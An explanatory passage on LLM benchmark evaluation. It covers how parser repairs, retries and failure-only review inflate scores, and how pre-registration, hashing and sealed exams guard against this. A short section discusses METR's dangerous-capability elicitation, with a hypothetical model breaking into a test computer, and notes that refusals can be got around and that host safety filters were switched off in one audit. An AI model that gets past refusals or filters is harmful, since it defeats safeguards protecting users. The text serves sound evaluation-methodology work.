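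Their own method lets the model reason freely, then makes it add a final answer in a fixed format by blocking any token that would break the format. It doesn't use a second LLM. They compared three ways of obtaining an answer from the same reasoning by SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on the last-letter task. Searching for a set phrase such as "answer is:" gave a score of 21.7%, having a larger LLM read the response gave 54.2%, and the fixed format gave 65.3%.

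Nguyen and colleagues present the correction as an advantage and attribute part of the gain to it, since the format can prevent the model from putting spaces between the letters. The 65.3% is a fair score for a system that includes this step, because the software doesn't use the gold answer and a user could run it too. But the model wrote new responses, so the 65.3% isn't a more accurate score for the responses that got 21.7%.

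The added answer can also contradict the response. In one maths problem, the model's reasoning ended with 52,500 and the formatted answer was 52. In another, it concluded that the answer was 0 and then entered 30. All four numbers were wrong, so the scores didn't change, but the same error could replace a correct answer with a wrong one or produce a correct answer by luck.

Asking the model again gives it another attempt. Suppose every attempt at every item has a 63% chance of being right, a 27% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of being invalid. One retry after each invalid response raises the expected score to

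63 + 0.10 × 63 = 69.3%

and unlimited retries raise it to 63 / 0.9, or 70%, the same as excluding invalid responses. This is legitimate if the retry depends only on the format, because a user's software could also detect a missing letter and ask again. The evaluator should then give every model the same number of retries and report the score as that of a system with retries.

The wording of the second request matters too. "Reply with one letter only" tells the model to restate its answer, while "check your answer" can lead it to change that answer. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to review its answers to multiple-choice questions, it often changed correct ones.

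Editing a model's answer by hand is the hardest repair to defend, because a small edit can contain the whole solution, as the human fix for the Django username bug did. Someone tidying a model's patch could make a change of that size without thinking of it as help.

### Why checking only the failures raises the score

People often find parser bugs by reading the responses that the software marked wrong. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the software wrongly rejects 40 of the right answers and wrongly accepts 40 of the wrong ones, the errors cancel and the reported score is still the correct 70%.

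An evaluator then reads the 300 responses marked wrong, finds the 40 right answers among them and restores the points. Every one of those repairs is justified, but the score is now 74%, because nobody looked for the 40 wrong answers that had passed. In general, if the true accuracy is a and the software accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, a perfect review of the failures produces a score of

a + (1 − a) × f

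which is never below a. The list of failures comes from comparing responses with the gold answers, so the held-out outcomes determine which responses get a second look, even if the person reading them never consults the gold answers.

Reviewing only the invalid responses is safer, since an evaluator can identify them without the gold answers, but it can still raise the score. An invalid response already scores zero, so repairing it can't lower the total. Some responses counted as valid may also deserve to be invalid, such as those of Primus-Merged, where the parser took the letter A from a repeated list of options. In both cases, the evaluator can fix the problem by applying the new rule to every response or by having people check a random sample of both passes and failures.

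Chen and Li's original parser accepted only an exact label or a one-letter code, ignoring surrounding spaces, and they kept all invalid responses in the data. They also applied an alternative parser to every response. This parser also accepted small variations and explanations that began with a clear label, and it didn't use the gold labels.

On FEVEROUS, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, the original rule rejected 4,481 of Llama-3.1-8B's 48,000 responses when the prompt asked for codes, and 2,379 of 48,000 when it asked for labels. The alternative parser recovered 27% of the rejected responses to the code prompt and 65% of those to the label prompt. The study's main finding for FEVEROUS was that better evidence helped more when the models were given more text, and the estimated size of this effect hardly changed with the alternative parser.

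### Keeping an LLM parser honest

Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *MedVision*, designed an LLM parser that can't supply answers of its own. Their benchmark asks models to locate structures in medical images, estimate the size of tumours, and measure angles and distances. The original parser read only numbers inside a pair of answer tags, so it rejected correct measurements written in any other way. The new procedure works as follows:

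1. If the original parser finds the required number of values, those values stand.
2. Otherwise, an LLM receives the text of the response, without the image or the gold answer. It must report the values and quote the sentence that states them.
3. A program checks that the quotation really occurs in the response.
4. The program reads the numbers from that part of the response itself, and accepts them only if they match what the LLM reported.

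Molfese and colleagues found that an LLM extractor could answer a question itself when the response didn't. In this procedure, the extractor has no image to measure, and the program accepts only numbers that appear in the response. The procedure records a missing answer as a separate outcome.

Across 18 models, the average share of readable responses rose from 92.2% to 98.6% for locating structures, from 81.7% to 94.5% for tumour size, and from 79.0% to 93.9% for angles and distances. The gains varied widely between models. On angles and distances, Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 9.2% to 99.6%, so almost all its failures were due to format, while Qwen3-VL-Thinking rose only from 83.0% to 84.9%. These percentages include every response with a readable measurement, whether or not the measurement was accurate.

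Some of the benchmark's accuracy figures, such as the average error, still leave out responses that the software could not read. Yao and colleagues therefore also report the share of all responses with an error below 10%, which counts an unreadable response as a miss.

The procedure only adds answers, so it doesn't correct responses the original parser misread. MedVision's documentation, *LLM-judge output parsing*, describes a partial check in which the LLM also re-reads the responses the original parser could handle, and the software reports how often the two agree. The documentation also warns that the LLM's output varies between runs, even at settings meant to remove randomness, and advises users to keep the saved output as the official record. Otherwise, an evaluator could rerun the LLM until the score improved.

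### Separating the parser from the prompt

When many responses are invalid, evaluators often improve the parser and add a formatting instruction to the prompt at the same time. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *FAER*, a study of training methods, and later realised they couldn't tell which change had helped. They then tested the two separately on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, using school maths problems from GSM8K.

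Their strict parser required the answer to be on the last line after a marker, and rejected boxed answers. The tolerant parser took the last number after the marker, or the last number in the response if there was no marker. After a trial on 64 problems, the researchers ran both prompts on 512 new ones. Before the second run, they stated how large a gain from the parser would count as confirmation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

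| Prompt | Strict parser | Tolerant parser |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| With formatting instruction | 84.6 | 85.0 |

With the original prompt, the tolerant parser changed the marks of 43 answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. This raised the score by 8.4 points (95% interval about 6 to 11). The responses were the same, so all the gain came from the parser.

With the tolerant parser, the formatting instruction changed the model's answer to 80 of the 512 problems, although the scores in the right-hand column differ by less than a point. The scores stayed close because 31 answers went from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right. On another test, the changes might not cancel out. An evaluator who wants to repair a finished run should therefore change only the parser, and treat a new prompt as a new configuration.

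These results also give real values for the scores compared at the start of this section. The strict parser could read 453 of the 512 original responses. Counting the other 59 as wrong gives a score of 77.3%, excluding them gives 87.4%, and reading them with the tolerant parser gives 85.7%.

### Counting invalid responses both ways

An evaluator who doesn't trust any repair can report a range. The lower end counts all invalid responses as wrong, and the upper end counts them all as right. In the example with 1,000 items, the range is 63% to 73%. For Hu and colleagues' original run, it is 77.3% to 88.9%, which includes the 85.7% from the tolerant parser.

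Statisticians call such ranges Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They require no assumption about the missing answers, but they do not include sampling error. If one model's range is 63% to 73% and another's is 66% to 67%, their ranking could depend entirely on the invalid responses.

Outcome-blind repair narrows the range. In the example, it settles 70 of the 100 invalid responses and leaves unresolved the 30 that name several options, so the range becomes 68% to 71%. The upper end equals the score from repair with the gold answers. That score is useful as a limit on what the model might have achieved, but misleading as an estimate of its performance.

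When nearly all results are missing, the bounds are too wide to be informative. Gemma-4 gave only two readable responses, so its bounds run from 0.2% to 100%. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem in one comparison of four training methods. Every run of three of the methods stopped before it could be tested, so the bounds couldn't rank any two of the four. In such cases the evaluator has to fix the cause and run the test again.

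### The case for fixing failures

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, takes nearly the opposite view to the no-repair rule. In its 2024 guidelines on capability elicitation, METR tells evaluators to fix "spurious" failures at test time, meaning failures that don't reflect a real lack of ability. It reasons that underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating one.

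Suppose a model is asked to break into a test computer. It finds the weakness, but the run ends because the evaluation software rejects the format of its command. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would correct the format in a minute. A developer who recorded the attempt as a failure might release the model without safeguards it needs.

This argument is especially strong for long tasks. If a formatting error stops a model at the third of fifty steps, counting the attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, but counting it as a success assumes the model would have completed the rest. Fixing the error and letting the model continue provides evidence of whether it can.

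The guidelines and the no-repair rule serve different purposes. A safety team wants to know what a determined user could get out of a model, and may reasonably accept an overestimate. Someone comparing two models needs errors that affect both equally, and repairs chosen by a person who has seen the failures are unlikely to have equal effects. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70%, it could sensibly act on the 71% or even the 73% in the example, though that figure would be unsuitable for an advertisement.

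Not every failure counts as spurious. Correcting the format of a command leaves the hard part to the model, but correcting the command itself may solve the problem for it. Evaluators can make this easier to judge by recording all interventions and reporting the score with and without them. They can also find and fix most formatting problems on practice items, which leaves fewer decisions to make during the real test.

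Which error to guard against also depends on the claim. If a developer wants to show that a model is reliable enough to recommend doses of medicine, overestimating its ability is the dangerous mistake, so unreadable answers should count against it.

### When the format is part of the test

Whether a malformed answer deserves credit depends on who will use the answers. A doctor reading MedVision responses could use a measurement in any format, so Qwen2.5-VL-32B's missing tags would hardly matter. A hospital program that reads only tagged answers would get nothing from about nine in ten of the model's responses on angles and distances. A benchmark can serve both users by reporting the share of responses a program can read separately from the accuracy of the measurements.

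For some tasks, correct formatting is part of a correct answer. A program with a missing bracket doesn't run, and an order form with the quantity in the wrong field results in the wrong order. If the user's own software would repair the problem automatically, the evaluator can include the same repair in the test. Otherwise the answer should count as a failure.

### Outages, cut-off responses and refusals

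After an outage, the evaluator should rerun the items listed in the error log. Dropping them is riskier, because faults may be more common on long responses, which may belong to harder questions. The grading software can also fail. When a request to the judge failed, Berriche and colleagues excluded the item from both the correct answers and the total, but they counted an empty response from the model as wrong.

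A response that exceeds a deliberate time or length limit counts as wrong, because such limits are part of the configuration. But a limit may be a mistake. Chen and Li allowed 16 tokens, plenty for a one-word label, but at least 92% of Llama's invalid responses on each of their three datasets had hit that limit. Many had begun to explain the answer. They note that only a new experiment could show whether longer responses would have been valid.

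If an evaluator raises the length limit after a run, continuing the cut-off responses from where they stopped gives the same result, on average, as using the higher limit from the start. Restarting them doesn't, because the model gets a second attempt at only those questions. It may give a short answer to a question on which it had begun a long, mistaken one.

For an ordinary user, a refusal is a failure to answer, so excluding refusals would reward a model for declining hard questions. But a refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because someone may find a way around it. The hosting company's filters may also block a request before the model can answer. Berriche and colleagues switched off these filters for the two proprietary models in their audit so that the questions' cybersecurity content wouldn't cause failed requests. The reported scores therefore describe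 the models without filters, and a customer whose account has them may get fewer answers.

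## What should be fixed before the run, and how can others check it?

Evaluators can avoid most of this inflation by deciding how to prompt the model, parse its responses and handle invalid ones before they see any test results. *Pre-registration* means recording those decisions in a dated form that others can check. Most countries require it for clinical trials, where drug developers also have an incentive to report only favourable results.

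### A model plan

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A or model B is better at maths, and has 600 problems whose answers are whole numbers. They set aside 100 for development and keep the other 500 for the test. The table gives a plan for the test, and every line applies to both models.

| Line | What the plan fixes | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version of each model and the company hosting it | Switching to whichever version or host scores higher |
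| Prompt | One text, which asks for a last line with "ANSWER:" and a whole number | Reporting the best of several prompts |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 16,000 tokens per response | Reporting the best temperature or length limit |
| Attempts | Four independent responses per problem | Retrying until a response passes, or reporting the best run |
| Selector | A majority vote that sees only the four extracted answers, with ties going to the earliest | Using the gold answer to pick a response |
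| Parser | The function printed below | Choosing the most generous reading |
| Invalid responses | Counted as wrong, with no repair | Reading unclear answers in a model's favour |
| Outages | Repeat a request only if the log shows a server error and no text arrived | Giving a model a second try at problems it got wrong |
| Denominator | All 500 problems, so 2,000 responses per model | Raising a score by leaving out hard problems |
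| Main metric | avg@4, with the majority-vote score as a secondary result | Promoting whichever metric looks best |
| Comparison | A's avg@4 minus B's, with a 95% interval from resampling the problems | Searching many comparisons for a favourable one |
| Stopping and re-running | No grading until all 4,000 responses are stored; if a bug affected the requests, repeat the whole run for both models | Stopping while one model is ahead, or repeating only disappointing runs |

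The last line matters because an evaluator who tests for a difference at the usual 5% level after every 100 problems, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly report a difference between equally good models about 14% of the time.

The plan should contain the parser as code, because a description such as "take the final answer" leaves room for interpretation. This Python function would do for a first draft:

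```python
import re

def parse(response):
    for pattern in [r"ANSWER:\s*(-?\d+)", r"\\boxed\{(-?\d+)\}"]:
        found = re.findall(pattern, response)
        if found:
            return int(found[-1])
    return None
```

The function takes the last whole number that follows "ANSWER:". If there isn't one, it takes the last whole number in a box. If it finds neither, the response is invalid. The function receives only the response, so it can't use the gold answer.

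The same principle can apply to an LLM extractor. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, a study of how models handle conflicting information, Pham Van and Tran (2026) pass long answers from every method through one shared extractor that is never given the gold answer.

If LLMs also grade the answers, the plan needs a rule for when they disagree. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) uses two LLM judges and has a person make the final decision on any round where they disagree by more than 25%. Zhang also found that a judge that was reliable in one imaginary world wasn't necessarily reliable in another, so evaluators should check a judge on the kind of task it will grade.

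### Finding bugs without using the test

The function above has a bug. It stops reading at a comma, so it reads "ANSWER: 1,024" as 1. Checking only the invalid responses wouldn't reveal this, because the function still returns a number.

The evaluator can find the bug by running both models on the 100 development problems and comparing the answers the parser extracts with those extracted by people who can't see the gold answers or grades. If the parser misreads 3% of a model's responses, a random sample of 100 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one misread response.

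The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends splitting a benchmark into three separate parts, with two to five items for examining the model's behaviour by hand, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. It says these percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of items usually matters more.

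Reserving 25% of the 600 maths problems for the test would give a test set of 150. At 70% accuracy, the standard error would be 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a test set of 500. The larger test set is better here because the evaluator only needs to debug one prompt and one parser. Comparing fifty prompts would require more development problems.

The Network also advises starting with small runs to catch bugs cheaply, and labelling every log to show whether it comes from a debugging, development or final run. Evaluators should keep the full inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the host, the settings and the exact version of the code. With those records, someone else can recalculate the score without paying to run the models again.

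### Showing that the plan came first

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one comma in the plan produces a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to write a second plan with the same hash. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash before the run and the plan afterwards, and readers can check that the two match.

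*Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, shows how many parts of an evaluation can be hashed. Its developers used development data to settle the prompts, parser and grading rules, then hashed the data files, model settings, prompts and code before scoring any test responses. They accepted a file of responses only if its dataset hash matched the frozen one and it contained responses to exactly the required questions. They calculated a strict grade and a more tolerant one from the same unchanged responses.

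A hash can also help show that a selector chose responses without using their grades. Hu and colleagues used a program to choose 32 of a model's solutions for training. The program recorded a hash of the list before looking up which solutions were correct.

A hash doesn't prove when someone wrote the file. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of prompts for a model specialised in ageing research, acknowledges this limitation of its own plan. Readers can confirm that the plan matches the published hash, but the only record of the date is in the researchers' private repository, so readers have to take the date on trust. Submitting the plan to a public registry that adds its own timestamp solves this problem.

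Plans often need changes, so evaluators should also keep a log of amendments. Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason and, most importantly, which results the evaluator had already seen. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies how models make sign errors in maths, used a separate plan for each model. The researchers froze the plan for a Qwen model on 31 August and recorded the results on 3 and 5 September. They froze the plan for a Gemma model on 13 September and withdrew one of its success criteria the same day, before taking any measurements. A dated log lets readers distinguish this from dropping a criterion after a failed test, which would look much worse.

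Outsiders can check that the plan matches its hash, run the parser on the stored responses, and confirm that there are 2,000 responses per model. They can't detect a complete run that the evaluator deleted, or tell whether the evaluator had tried the test before writing the plan.

### PREP-Eval and the Network's guidance

Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, describe a procedure for planning, registering and reporting any evaluation of an AI system. It has six phases:

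1. State the purpose of the evaluation, what it will measure, and the available staff, money and computing power.
2. Choose the tests and the analysis, and justify both.
3. Write the project plan, ask others to review it, and register it with a timestamp.
4. Run pilots, document any changes they lead to, and collect the full data.
5. Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis, and check its assumptions.
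6. Draw conclusions and publish a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The model plan above would come from the second and third phases. Carro and colleagues allow public or private registration, but point out that publishing the registration makes it harder to register a study that is already finished. If reviewers ask for changes to the plan, someone who has already collected the data can't make them.

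Phase 5 is a weak point for benchmark scores because it lets evaluators explore the results and adjust the analysis before carrying out the planned one. They must explain the change later, so readers can see it, but the score may still be too high. An evaluator can rule this out by calculating the planned score before exploring anything.

The procedure has had little testing. Carro and colleagues give six examples, of which five apply it to existing studies after the fact and one is hypothetical. Three of the examples stop at registration, so they show what a plan would contain but not whether registering one changes the scores that evaluators report.

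The International Network's document, published in July 2026, calls pre-registration best practice. By its definition, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start work with the model. Drafting the report early is useful because evaluators have to decide which number will go in the first table before they have any results. The document draws on Network members' experience and doesn't report a test of the practice. It also doesn't say which steps an evaluator with a small budget should prioritize.

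### Registering before the model exists

Pre-registration works in medicine because the patients' results don't exist yet when the plan is registered. With a public benchmark and a released model, an evaluator can get the results first and then register a plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for researchers who use LLMs to label data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it together with criteria for which future models count, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The criteria have to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researcher could wait for a model that gives the desired result.

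Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which any finding would be false. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by people or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them, because no LLM was widely available at the time. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, as expected without any change in diet.

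The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models. Some prompts were neutral, while others nudged the model towards the false finding, for example by calling the supposed diet programme promising. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | Share that failed (95% interval) |
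|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5 to 87.5) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2 to 83.7) |

Most of these results came from models that already existed, so Thomas and colleagues also registered the experiment itself, on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

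Many of the manipulations on the diary task may have been luck. A model that flipped a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach the 53% threshold about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 successes reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Configurations that succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, close to the success rate for all diary results, which was about a quarter. Earlier success was therefore almost useless for predicting the next model's result. It was more useful on the review task, where 26% of the manipulations carried over to the next model, compared with a success rate of 12% for all results.

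The protection comes from committing to a configuration. Using a newer model isn't enough on its own, since four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated with at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who waited and then searched would usually have found one. The method also didn't hide real effects. When the researchers added a true difference to the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a repeat with the same model did.

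An outside evaluator could use the same method for a benchmark by registering the prompt, parser and metric before a model's release. But registration offers little protection when developers test their own models, because they can run a model for months before releasing it. Evaluators with early access can also run the model before its release.

One of the registered rules would also need changing. Thomas and colleagues retry each invalid response once and exclude it if the second attempt also fails. Registering this rule stops the researcher from choosing which responses to exclude, but the exclusions could still inflate a benchmark score.

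### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose hiding the test instead. In their "LLM Olympiad", organisers collect new tasks and keep even the type of task secret. They publish the rules in advance, including the input and output formats, time and length limits, and scoring method. Developers then submit their models by a deadline, after which nobody can change a submission. The organisers run all the submissions with the same software, then release the tasks, code and results.

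Several of the rules match lines in the model plan. The organisers publish a hash of the encrypted tasks before testing, so they can't replace a question later. They decide in advance how to score timeouts, and might allow one retry after a temporary server fault and none otherwise. If they find a bug in the scoring software, they disclose it, fix it and run every submission again.

A developer could still build twenty versions of a model, but would have to choose one without seeing its exam score. This guarantee is stronger when the organisers run the model on their own computers, because a developer who keeps it on a company server could change it during the exam or send the questions to a different system. Cruz and Aji would therefore list the two kinds of results separately.

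Cruz and Aji suggest a pilot with 5 to 10 tasks of 100 to 500 questions each. With so few tasks, the ranking could depend heavily on which ones the organisers picked. Cruz and Aji report no results from such an exam, so it isn't clear whether enough people would write good tasks for it or whether the secrets would be kept.

### A registered study that never reached its final test

Hu and colleagues followed such rules when they tested whether training Qwen3-1.7B on a well-chosen selection of its own solutions would make it better at school maths.

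Their plan required the parser to read at least 90% of the responses to 32 practice problems before a model could take the test. In the pilot, it read between 72% and 88% of the responses from four versions of the model. Of the 26 responses it couldn't read, 25 were complete but in the wrong format. The researchers recorded an amendment that changed both the parser and the prompt, so they later had to test the two changes separately.

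That later test had its own registered plan. The researchers excluded every training problem they had already used, and said they would count the parser's effect as confirmed only if the lower end of the 95% interval was above 2 points. Before starting, they reran 64 earlier problems with both prompts to check that the software still worked the same way. All 128 responses were identical to the stored ones.

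In the main experiment, the trained models scored slightly lower on average than the original model's 80.1% with each of three ways of choosing the solutions, but none of the differences was statistically clear. In the next stage, 9 of the 12 training runs stopped early under the plan's rules.

The researchers then repaired the training software and looked for unused test problems. They wanted 512 for a final test, but they had already accessed 973 of the benchmark's 1,319, which left 346. They set these aside and started three trial runs. All three soon triggered a registered rule to stop training if the model became worse at predicting a set of correct solutions. The plan didn't allow the researchers to continue, so they never opened the final test.

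The stopping rule may have been a mistake. It used solutions written by people, while the model was learning from its own solutions. The model might have been getting worse at maths, or only moving away from the human style of writing. The plan included training on the human solutions, which would have helped to distinguish the two, but the rule stopped the study first.

The plan therefore kept Hu and colleagues from searching for a favourable result, but it also left their main question unanswered. The 346 problems remain unused. Hu and colleagues published the status of all 60 recorded runs from the two campaigns, including those that failed or were blocked.

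### Can a frozen plan freeze a bug?

Suppose nobody notices the comma bug in the model plan before the test. Of the 500 problems, 40 have answers of at least 1,000. Model A writes these answers with commas and gets 30 of them right every time, while model B leaves the commas out. Scored as planned, A gets 64% and B gets 67%. With the bug fixed, A gets 70% and B still gets 67%.

The evaluator should report the planned scores first, because nobody could have chosen their rules to suit these results, and put the corrected scores beside them. The corrected scores are probably closer to the truth in this case. Readers can judge that for themselves, since "1,024" means the same number whatever the gold answer is, and they can run the new function on both models' stored responses.

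Reporting both scores doesn't reveal bugs the evaluator never looked for, perhaps because they had hoped for the planned scores. The plan can address this by requiring people to read 100 random test responses from each model before anyone calculates a score.

The evaluator also can't correct a score if the responses don't contain the necessary information. If 16,000 tokens turns out to be too few, no parser can recover an answer that the model never reached. The evaluator has to rerun the test with a higher limit and should report this as a new configuration. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* has a strict version of this rule, in which any repair that changes the requests, the parsing, the scoring or the order of the calls must get a new label so that its results can't be mixed with the earlier ones.

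A plan can also commit researchers to a measure that is wrong from the start. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) studied whether LLMs can propose hypotheses that are both true and surprising. They could check exactly whether each hypothesis was true, using published tables of experimental results. To measure surprise, they asked other LLMs how likely a given change was to have a higher effect under a certain condition.

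Several registered tests confirmed that Claude models scored better on this measure after seeing the results of cheap experiments. Yang and Shi later found that the measure was biased, because its value depended on whether a hypothesis predicted a higher or a lower effect. When they registered a corrected version that covered three outcomes (higher, lower and no meaningful difference) and rescored the stored hypotheses, the improvement disappeared. Pre-registration had stopped them from choosing the measure after seeing the results, but it didn't ensure that the measure was valid.

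They published a table that marks each claim as registered or added later, and lists the original finding as refuted. Readers need to see both the registered and the corrected result to know that the original finding was refuted and that the measure had changed.

### Other objections

**A prompt that works well for model A may confuse model B.** Fixing one prompt in advance therefore makes the comparison consistent but not fair. The International Network says that evaluators should always score all models in the same way, but may use different prompts if they want to know what each model can do. The plan could give each model the same number of trial prompts on the development problems and then freeze the best prompt for each. A corrected parser can recover right answers that B gave in an unexpected format, but not answers that B got wrong because the format led it to reason badly.

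**People can look at a public test before registering.** An evaluator could try twenty configurations, register the best one and then repeat that run as the planned evaluation. The winner's curse can then inflate the registered score too. Reporting a corrected score beside the planned one doesn't remove this inflation, because the evaluator chose the plan using the test results. Only new questions, a sealed test or a model the evaluator has never run can prevent this.

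Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators can still explore other analyses after writing a plan. The plan only lets readers see which analyses they chose in advance. An evaluator who follows the model plan could still test ten more prompts afterwards, as long as the report presents them as extra results.

Making these decisions in advance takes time, but Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators have to make most of them anyway, and that making them early can reveal a problem, such as too few questions, before anyone has paid for a run. They also admit that their full procedure may take more resources than the alternatives because it requires documentation throughout. They advise against it for very urgent evaluations, purely exploratory work, and routine tests whose methods are already standard.

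The time and effort required depend on the method. A plan like the one above fits on a page, and an evaluator can reuse most of it for the next model. Thomas and colleagues calculate that waiting for an unreleased model would have taken a median of 10.3 days between August 2025 and May 2026. A sealed exam takes much longer. Cruz and Aji's timetable totals 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing.
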